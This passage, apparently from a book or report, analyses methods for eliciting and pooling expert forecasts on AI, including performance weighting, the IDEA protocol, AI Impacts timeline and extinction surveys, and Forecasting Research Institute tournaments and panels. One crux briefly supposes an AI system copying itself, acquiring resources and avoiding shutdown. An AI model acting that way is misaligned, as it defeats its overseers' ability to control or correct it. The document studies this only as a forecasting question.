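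Ten questions is a small sample for decisions this drastic. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 60% of the time still has a one-in-six chance of missing no more than two of the ten, and would then look almost perfectly calibrated.

### Whether performance weights beat equal ones

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights on the same panels, using 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of them. But this comparison is biased towards performance weights, because it uses the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge the results. A fairer test would use the questions the studies were meant to answer, but analysts rarely learn the answers to those.

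Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the calibration questions, tested the pooled forecast on the rest, and repeated this for many different splits. The advantage of performance weighting shrank, but when they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, it still beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

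"Beat" here means a higher product of statistical accuracy and informativeness. Performance weighting scored only about 75% as high as equal weighting on accuracy, but its forecasts were roughly twice as informative, so its product was higher. This is to be expected, because an equal-weight pool of experts who disagree is very wide, and the truth seldom falls outside it. An engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall may accept some loss of accuracy for a narrower range, but someone assessing a possible catastrophe may prefer the wide one, because the narrow one is more likely to leave out what actually happens.

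In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued that performance weights did not clearly outperform equal weights on questions that had not been used to set them, but he had only a small sample of studies. Other researchers then ran their own cross-validations on Cooke's published database, which Cooke reviewed in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013). Their conclusions depended partly on how they split the questions between setting the weights and testing them, because a handful of questions is too few for either. Colson and Cooke's larger study answers the complaint about sample size, but Cooke invented the method, and the study leaves open whether someone who does well on calibration questions also does well on the question that matters.

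### The IDEA protocol

Researchers at the University of Melbourne, including Mark Burgman and Anca Hanea, developed the IDEA protocol as a compromise between Delphi and open discussion. Each expert first investigates the question and answers it privately. A facilitator then shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses why they differ, what evidence is relevant and whether everyone interpreted the question the same way, without having to reach a consensus. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator aggregates these, usually by taking an equal-weight mean.

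To estimate a quantity under the protocol, experts give four answers in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. They consider the extremes first so that they do not fix on a best guess and then add a token margin around it. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own level of confidence than when they had to give a range for a set level, such as 80%.

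The analyst then stretches or shrinks everyone's range to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess for the arrival of AGI is 2040, and they are 60% confident that it will arrive between 2032 and 2070. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 2028 to 2085. This adjustment is crude, and for some answers it would produce dates in the past.

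The Melbourne researchers tested an early version in the IARPA tournament, and Hanea and colleagues reported in 2017 that forecasts were more accurate on average after discussion than before. In another field test, published in 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues randomly divided 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef into eight groups, which remotely answered 14 questions about the reef's near future. When the outcomes were known, the group averages had almost always outperformed individual judgements, and the second round had improved both. One benefit of discussion was that it removed ambiguities in the questions.

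The reef study had no groups that estimated twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time to think. It also had only 14 questions. In 2020 Hemming and colleagues added Cooke's performance weights to the protocol and found that the weights could improve the pooled judgements but were not guaranteed to. They left decision-makers to judge whether the weights were worth the extra work.

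A dissenter in an IDEA group can answer objections directly instead of relying on the organisers to summarise the argument, and their second estimate counts as much as anyone else's. But keeping estimates private only partly protects against the influence of a forceful speaker. Researchers have since applied the IDEA protocol to the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### From next year to 2050

A panel on AI can use all these methods for questions that resolve within a year or two, such as how well the best system will do on a particular test. The organisers can train the panellists, let them discuss their reasons, score them, and give more weight to those who do well.

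Forecasts about 2050 cannot yet be scored this way. In the IARPA tournament, the median question stayed open for 82 days, and 2050 is roughly a hundred times as far away. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that the skill of 743 forecasters was surprisingly consistent, but only over two years and on questions of the same kind. Nobody has shown that people who forecast well one year ahead also forecast well thirty years ahead.

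Results from forecasting tournaments may not carry over to AGI. Tournament forecasters learned their scores and could correct their habits, whereas someone forecasting AGI may wait decades for feedback. Much of the superforecasters' accuracy also came late in a question's life. Their average score fell from 0.25 in the first week to 0.07 in the last, where lower is better, as events made the answer clearer. A forecast for 2050 that a government requests now is more like a first-week forecast. Superforecasters were better than others at those too, but they could often start from the historical frequency of similar events, which is not available for AGI.

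Extremising is riskier still. Applying the exponent of 2.43 from Baron and colleagues' experts to a pooled 5% chance of AI catastrophe would reduce it to under 0.1%. The exponent of 1.32 that the tournament used for superforecasters would reduce it to about 2%. An analyst would need a set of resolved questions about AI catastrophes to choose between these figures.

Cooke's model would need calibration questions that resemble a forecast of AGI. An analyst could ask about past growth in computing power or recent test results, but an expert who knows those figures well may have no special insight into what remains to be invented. Because one expert can receive nearly all the weight, the choice of ten calibration questions could determine whether the published date is 2035 or 2070. An analyst who uses performance weights for AGI should therefore also publish the equal-weight result and each expert's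 own forecast.

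## Surveys of AI researchers and the choices behind their headline dates

When nobody can score experts on the question that matters, the simplest method is to ask many of them once and weight their answers equally. AI Impacts has done this four times, and its surveys are often cited for claims about when AI researchers expect machines to outperform people. Respondents never see each other's answers, so they are not drawn towards the median, an effect Dalkey measured in his students. But the organisers make several decisions between collecting the answers and publishing a date, and some of these move the date by decades.

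### Four surveys since 2016

AI Impacts chooses whom to invite by publication record. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four venues, and almost four times as many people took part. For the fourth survey, in December 2024, it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues during 2023. Portfolio.hu reports that 2,052 people replied, and that the organisers analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

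The surveys contain two main questions about timing. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Dates from other surveys may refer to an easier milestone. For example, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* used HLMI to mean a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person.

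The table gives the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the last row come from Portfolio.hu, which also gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

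Older forecasts had instead moved later. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) judged by eye that the median forecast had moved about a year later for each year that passed. He suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems reckless and anything later overconfident. All four HLMI dates in the table fall within that range. But this habit would not explain why the wait has more than halved.

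The largest change, 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around when ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts also widened its sample between those surveys, so the comparison mixes changes of mind with a change in who was invited. The five-year change between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret because the venues stayed the same, although the response rate was lower.

### From three answers to one date

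In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half receive fixed years and supply the probabilities, for instance the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half receive fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the number of years.

Three points do not give a forecast for every year, so the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers. They use the gamma distribution, whose curves rise from zero towards 100%, and adjust two numbers that set the shape and timing. The chosen numbers minimise the squared differences between the curve and the person's three probabilities. The analysts then take the mean probability across all the curves for each calendar year, which is a linear pool, and find the year in which this mean reaches 50%. In 2023, this method gave 2047 for HLMI, based on 1,714 people's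 answers.

The headline date therefore comes from averaging probabilities rather than the dates that people gave, because a few enormous answers would make an average of dates useless. Among respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, Adamczewski found a median answer of 20 years and a mean of 1,310 years. For full automation, the mean was about 784,000 years. When probabilities are averaged, somebody who writes "a million years" can pull the curve down no further than somebody who thinks the event will never happen.

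The raw answers also show how little the respondents agreed. The next table gives the 2023 answers from those who were given fixed years. Fifteen per cent of them gave the figure in the second column or lower, and 15% gave the figure in the last column or higher.

| HLMI within | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
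| 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

At least one in seven respondents thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was very unlikely within 40 years, and at least one in seven thought it was nearly certain within that time, so the summary "AI researchers expect human-level machines by 2047" doesn't describe the views of either group.

### How the wording moves the date

In the table above, the median respondent who was given fixed years put a 50% chance on HLMI within 40 years (by 2063), while the median respondent who was given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 20 years away (in 2043). AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the difference comes from the form of the question. After the analysts fit and average the curves, those for the two halves of the sample still reach 50% about 17 years apart, and the published date of 2047 is a mixture of the two. Sarma and colleagues estimate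 framing effects within a single definition at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the gap here.

The way a question is framed also changes forecasts about ordinary jobs. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when it asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

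The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a 50% date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet in all four surveys it comes more than 50 years later.

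AI Impacts defines full automation as the time when machines "could be built" to do the work, whether or not any employer uses them. This conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' explanation of the gap, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have overlooked the definition and imagined actual deployment, such as hospitals without surgeons. They may also have found it easier to think of obstacles when picturing a whole job than an abstract list of tasks. According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers say that they do not know why the gap is so large, and that the definitions and question formats may explain part of it.

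Whatever the cause of the gap between the HLMI and full automation dates, the choice of which one to quote changes the headline date by several decades. Adamczewski found evidence that the HLMI results circulate far more widely, so the public mostly hears the earlier date.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to find out which of the organisers' decisions affect the result. He changed the curve fitted to each person's answers, the pooling rule, the treatment of the two definitions, and how the results show disagreement.

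Adamczewski first examined the gamma curves fitted to each person's answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points. The typical fit was acceptable but some were poor, partly because the fitting method treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. One respondent gave full automation or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three points, and the pooled forecast barely changed. In the worst fits he examined, the error was always at the person's 10% or 90% point and never at the 50% point, which helps to explain why the headline date changed so little.

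Replacing the mean of the curves with the median had a large effect. In the raw answers about full automation within 50 years, the mean was 25% but the median was only 10%, because a majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which raise the mean but not the median. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves cluster near zero and near 100%. Suppose 45% of respondents are practically certain that full automation will have happened by some year and 55% are practically certain that it won't have. The mean is about 45% and the median is close to zero. If the proportions are reversed, the mean rises only to about 55%, but the median jumps to nearly 100%. A median curve therefore starts below the mean curve, then rises steeply past it, which makes a divided group look confident.

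Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was the better rule, but he chose it because it gives the same result for probabilities and for years. He also tried the geometric mean of odds with extreme probabilities limited to a fixed range. The result roughly matched the ordinary mean only when he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every probability above 90% to 90%. He thought these limits were too severe, because the survey had asked half of the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

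His third change was to combine the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate. The table compares the result with his reproductions of the two original analyses. His code gives 2110 for full automation, whereas Grace and colleagues give 2116.

| Question | Pooling rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
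| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey can support a headline of 2047, 2073 or 2110. The date of 2843 arises because the mean cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of the curves remain near zero. In the combined forecast, 55 years separate the 20% and 80% dates, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone, even though the combined data contain more disagreement. The range is narrower because the forecast uses the median, and it is not a sign that the experts are more certain.

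Combining the two questions is also debatable. It stops people from picking whichever date suits them, but if respondents misunderstood one of the questions, the combined answer includes their mistake. Adamczewski reported moderate confidence in this change.

He was most confident about showing the range of opinion, a change that does not affect the pooled date. His chart shades the middle half of the respondents' curves. This half runs from 1% to 60% in 2048, the year in which the pooled chance is 20%, and from 25% to 100% in 2103. For short summaries, he recommends giving the 20% and 80% dates and not quoting the 50% date alone.

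### The extinction answers

Every survey since 2016 has included a question about catastrophe, and the gap between the mean and median answers is wide. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The mean was 16.2% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio.hu, 18.3% in 2024.

The median shows that half the respondents gave that figure or more, but not how much more. The mean reflects the size of the higher answers, and suits a reader who thinks any respondent might be right and cannot tell which.

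A high mean can come from a few people who answered 100% or from a broad group of worried respondents, and the 2024 results help to show which. The organisers combined the answers to three versions of the question and found a mean of 18.2%. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 49% gave less than 10%, so together they contributed less than 4.9 percentage points to the mean. The other 51% contributed more than 13 points, so their answers must have averaged at least 26%. About a quarter of all respondents gave 25% or more, which is too many to treat as a few outliers.

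The median also exaggerates the change between the two surveys. It doubled, while the mean rose by about an eighth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. If two in every hundred respondents in the combined 2024 data had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

Another drawback of medians is that they may not add up to 100% when respondents divide 100% among several outcomes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, gives medians for the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity: 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad (for example, human extinction). These add up to only 80%. The 2023 means for the same five outcomes were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which add up to 100%. Anyone calculating the expected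 consequences of HLMI can use the means directly but would have to adjust the medians.

Wording seems to affect estimates of extinction risk less than it affects dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that respondents in 2023 answered four different questions about extinction or comparable outcomes, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other. The 10% median was for extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability should not exceed that of the outcome from any cause. The respondents as a group were therefore modestly inconsistent.

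All four questions, however, suggest extinction to the respondent and require a number. Another survey asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and only 3% named a threat to human existence, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

The two results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in a similar order. In 2024, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46% said so about a powerful AI with badly set goals. The open question measures which problems come to mind first, so it is a poor guide to how likely researchers think the worst problem is.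 The AI Impacts question measures that probability, but some respondents may have come up with a number on the spot.

News reports often omit these details. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines in January 2024 reported the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive, and the 5% was the median of answers that varied very widely.

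### Who answers, and what they never hear

Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not take part. If those who worry about AI were more willing to reply, the results would overstate the field's concern. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the rest. Their share of the invited population would then be about 34% instead of the reported 51%. If they were three times as likely to respond, it would be about 26%, which is still a large minority.

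Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Such checks are reassuring only about characteristics that the organisers can look up, which do not include a non-respondent's views on extinction. Müller and Bostrom attempted a more direct test in their earlier survey. Muehlhauser recounts that they put extra pressure on 17 non-respondents. Two then replied, and both expected HLMI earlier than the mean and median respondent, but two people are too few to reveal much.

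The choice of whom to invite can affect a survey's results more than who replies. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited AI scientists gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI, ten years later than the full sample. The make-up of the group may also help explain the results of *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI and existential risk. Before the event, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 40–60%. The paper lists five likely reasons why this is far above AI researchers' answers: the audience had chosen to attend, it came from a different population, the question was worded slightly differently, people picked a range instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced considerably in the two or more years since the 2023 survey.

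AI Impacts' sample probably contains too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Some of their leaders expect AGI within a few years, so including more of their staff might bring the date forward. These employees see unreleased systems, but they also have a financial interest in the technology's success, and it is hard to say which affects their forecasts more. The 2024 answers were also more than 18 months old when published, and the HLMI date had moved by five years in the 14 months between the previous survey and this one.

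The survey keeps every minority answer unchanged, so the spread fairly records how much the researchers in the sample disagree. AI Impacts released the 2023 data, so Adamczewski could recover the range of opinion that the published date did not show. But respondents who misread a question have no chance to find out. In a Delphi panel, the organisers could show those who forecast full automation for 2116 that others expect machines to do every task by 2047, and ask both groups to explain. Some would probably discover that they had misread the question as one about adoption.

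In 2015 Muehlhauser proposed a Delphi-style study of AI timelines. He wanted the panel to include people who had thought about the subject for years, along with AI scientists who had given very different answers to a survey. His own conversations suggest that such a panel might converge less than its organisers hoped. He could sometimes identify an apparent reason why another person's timeline differed from his, and occasionally changed that person's mind about it. But the person's overall date rarely moved, so he suspected that it had not come from the reasons they had discussed.

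## Forecasting panels on AI: persuasion, disagreement and accuracy so far

Researchers can test Muehlhauser's suspicion about people's stated reasons by bringing together people who disagree, rewarding them for persuading each other, and comparing their forecasts before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, with 169 people in 2022 and 22 in 2023. Since 2025 it has also surveyed a standing panel about AI roughly once a month. A few of these forecasts can now be checked against what happened, which gives a first, small record of accuracy.

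### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters, chosen for their records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The organisers set 172 questions, some due within two years and others not until 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts to supply knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, and for the two groups to converge on good forecasts.

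Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team read a summary of another team's discussion. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The repeated forecasts and written reasons resemble a Delphi study, but participants argued with each other directly instead of reading a summary prepared by the organisers. Team members were also only partly anonymous. One participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, remembered a team of about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". A username hides a famous professor's reputation, but people who have already shared a team with someone can still tell which group that person belongs to.

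Organisers can pay for accuracy on questions that close in 2024 but not on those that close in 2100, so they also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and paid bonuses to those who did this well and wrote persuasive reasons. The institute calls this ability intersubjective accuracy. Participants who were better at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the low forecasts are right, because people often assume that others think as they do. People with ordinary views will therefore tend to predict the group better than people with unusual views, whoever is correct.

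In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median probability of each by 2100. The experts in the first two rows are the AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
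| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratios between their forecasts were similar. The AI specialists' probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from nuclear war, the experts gave 0.55% and the superforecasters 0.074%, a ratio of more than seven. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so much of the disagreement may be about how easily humanity could die out from any cause rather than about AI in particular.

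Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain some of the remaining disagreement. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 when the organisers told them to assume that AGI, or AI with comparable economic effects, would arrive by 2070.

Opinions also varied widely within each group. The median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by 2030 at one in a million, but at least one initially put it above 20%, and the lowest recorded answer was zero.

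### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side towards the other. They point out that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, since a well-informed opponent's forecast is itself evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no outcome can prove them wrong for decades.

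Two results fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, for which they would soon be scored. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Neither result proves that the worried participants were wrong, because someone can reasonably expect a quiet decade followed by a disaster. A superforecaster who gives 0.38% for 2100 also faces as little risk of embarrassment as a specialist who gives 3%.

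Participants offered more practical reasons. One recalled that a single forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes, and that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another had never seen a written comment thread lead anyone to usefully change their mind, and kept wanting to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

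Dropout may also have affected the results. A commenter on the announcement put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might end humanity. This is speculation, but recruitment had already skewed the sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' medians are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

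The low estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a related survey of the public, people asked to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, since the experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that the difference in the public survey was so large that even a much weaker effect could change the medians by a factor of a thousand. This makes it harder to read 0.38% as a precise belief, though it wouldn't explain why the two groups disagreed, because both used the same format.

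### Longer discussion in a smaller group

In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues ran a second study that addresses several of these complaints. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises the study's working paper, published in March 2024. An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the worried experts.

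The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, writing to each other and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried expert put in 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement that remained.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a similarly grave collapse of civilisation. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among worried experts. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the discussions.

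How much the groups converged depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth, and nearly all of that came from the worried experts. In log odds, where going from 0.10% to 0.12% counts as a real change, the worried experts covered about 5% of the original gap and the sceptics about 3%. The choice of pooling rule also matters more here than the discussions did. The arithmetic mean of the two final medians is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Hardly anyone in either camp would accept the first figure, and the second is 14 times the sceptics' final median.

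The organisers also asked each side to look for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that learning the answer to a top crux would narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

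An invented example helps explain why the figure is so low. Suppose a worried expert forecasts 20%, thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluators will find this ability, and would move to 24% if they did and 16% if they did not. A sceptic forecasts 0.1%, gives the finding a 10% chance, and would move to 0.55% or 0.05%. Both are coherent, because each person's present forecast equals the average of their two possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each is. If the evaluators find nothing, the gap narrows from 19.9 points to about 16. If they find the ability, the gap widens to more than 23 points, even though the sceptic becomes more than five times as worried. A sceptic who starts that low needs several pieces of alarming news, or one overwhelming piece, before the two forecasts come close.

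Cruxes also need precise definitions, which are hard to write for technology that does not exist yet. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong complained that one of the criteria would be far harder to meet than the others for models that run on specialised hardware, since a human would need a team of engineers to meet it.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried expert 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to become far better than people at everything that matters, including physical work. They also thought that AI systems were less likely to develop goals that lead to human extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult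 even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger.

The forecasts were much closer over longer periods. For the next thousand years, the worried experts gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, a large fall in population and very low human well-being. The worried experts put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. The median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Many of the sceptics regarded their own numbers as worryingly high, though their forecasts for 2100 alone could suggest that they thought AI was safe.

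More fundamentally, the two sides started from different comparisons. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried experts from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried experts were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting. Neither side had overlooked the other's starting point, so sharing more information would not have removed the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues describe the same pattern outside forecasting studies, among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

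The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so people with more moderate views might have moved further. But after this study, the tournament's result is hard to attribute to too little time or a poor format. Organisers of any panel also have to decide what to publish, because when two well-informed camps understand each other and still differ by a factor of more than 150, a single pooled number hides that disagreement, which is the main finding.

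### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025, does not try to make its members agree. About once a month, the institute surveys several hundred experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists write down their reasons, and the institute publishes an analysis of those reasons.

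Most surveys contain new questions, so until wave 8 it was impossible to compare panel members' answers over time. In that wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time. It had asked nine months earlier how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

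The same people answered both times, so a change in who took part cannot explain the rise, as it might in the surveys of AI researchers. The averages understate how much individual forecasts changed. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The superforecasters also moved closer to the experts as their forecasts rose. Nine months of AI news changed their forecasts more visibly than four months of argument had changed those of participants in the tournament, although the questions were different.

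In the same wave, the experts and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, and the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% somewhere around 2057. AI Impacts' surveys gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey), even though that milestone includes physical work, which the panel's definition of AGI excludes.

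The AGI question resolves by a vote of the panel, which avoids arguments about whether a particular test measures general intelligence. But forecasts of votes are easy to misreport. Another LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), objected that the question had not asked for a probability. If every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, even though none of them thought a majority could choose it. The institute corrected the wording in its report. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks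 for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

The panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), also divides the spread of the pooled forecasts into the uncertainty each expert expresses and the disagreement between experts. The two parts were about equal. Averaging the experts' probabilities gives a pooled forecast whose variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If every expert were equally uncertain, the pooled forecast would therefore have a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large as any one expert's. Averaging the experts' quantiles instead would remove most of the variance from disagreement, and with it about half of the total variance.

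### What the panel expects to go wrong

In wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists about catastrophes caused by AI, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panellists answered separately for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

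| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question in this way separates panellists' views on how fast AI will progress from their views on how dangerous it would be at a given pace. Leaving aside the scenario of moderate progress, a panellist who accepted both figures for 2100 would give an overall risk of 2.8% if they thought rapid progress 10% likely, and 6% if they thought it 50% likely. Two panellists who gave these answers would disagree only about the pace of AI, although their overall figures might suggest that they disagreed about its dangers. Pace cannot explain the whole gap between the two camps of 2023, however, because it changes the median expert's forecast by a factor of five and the camps were much further apart than that.

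Superforecasters aren't always less worried than experts. Asked about an event by 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2035. The experts' figures therefore imply about a 31% chance of one by then. When the tournament asked about extinction, which has no precedent, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts. They gave a higher probability for this event, for which panellists could think of failures in critical infrastructure or large cyberattacks.

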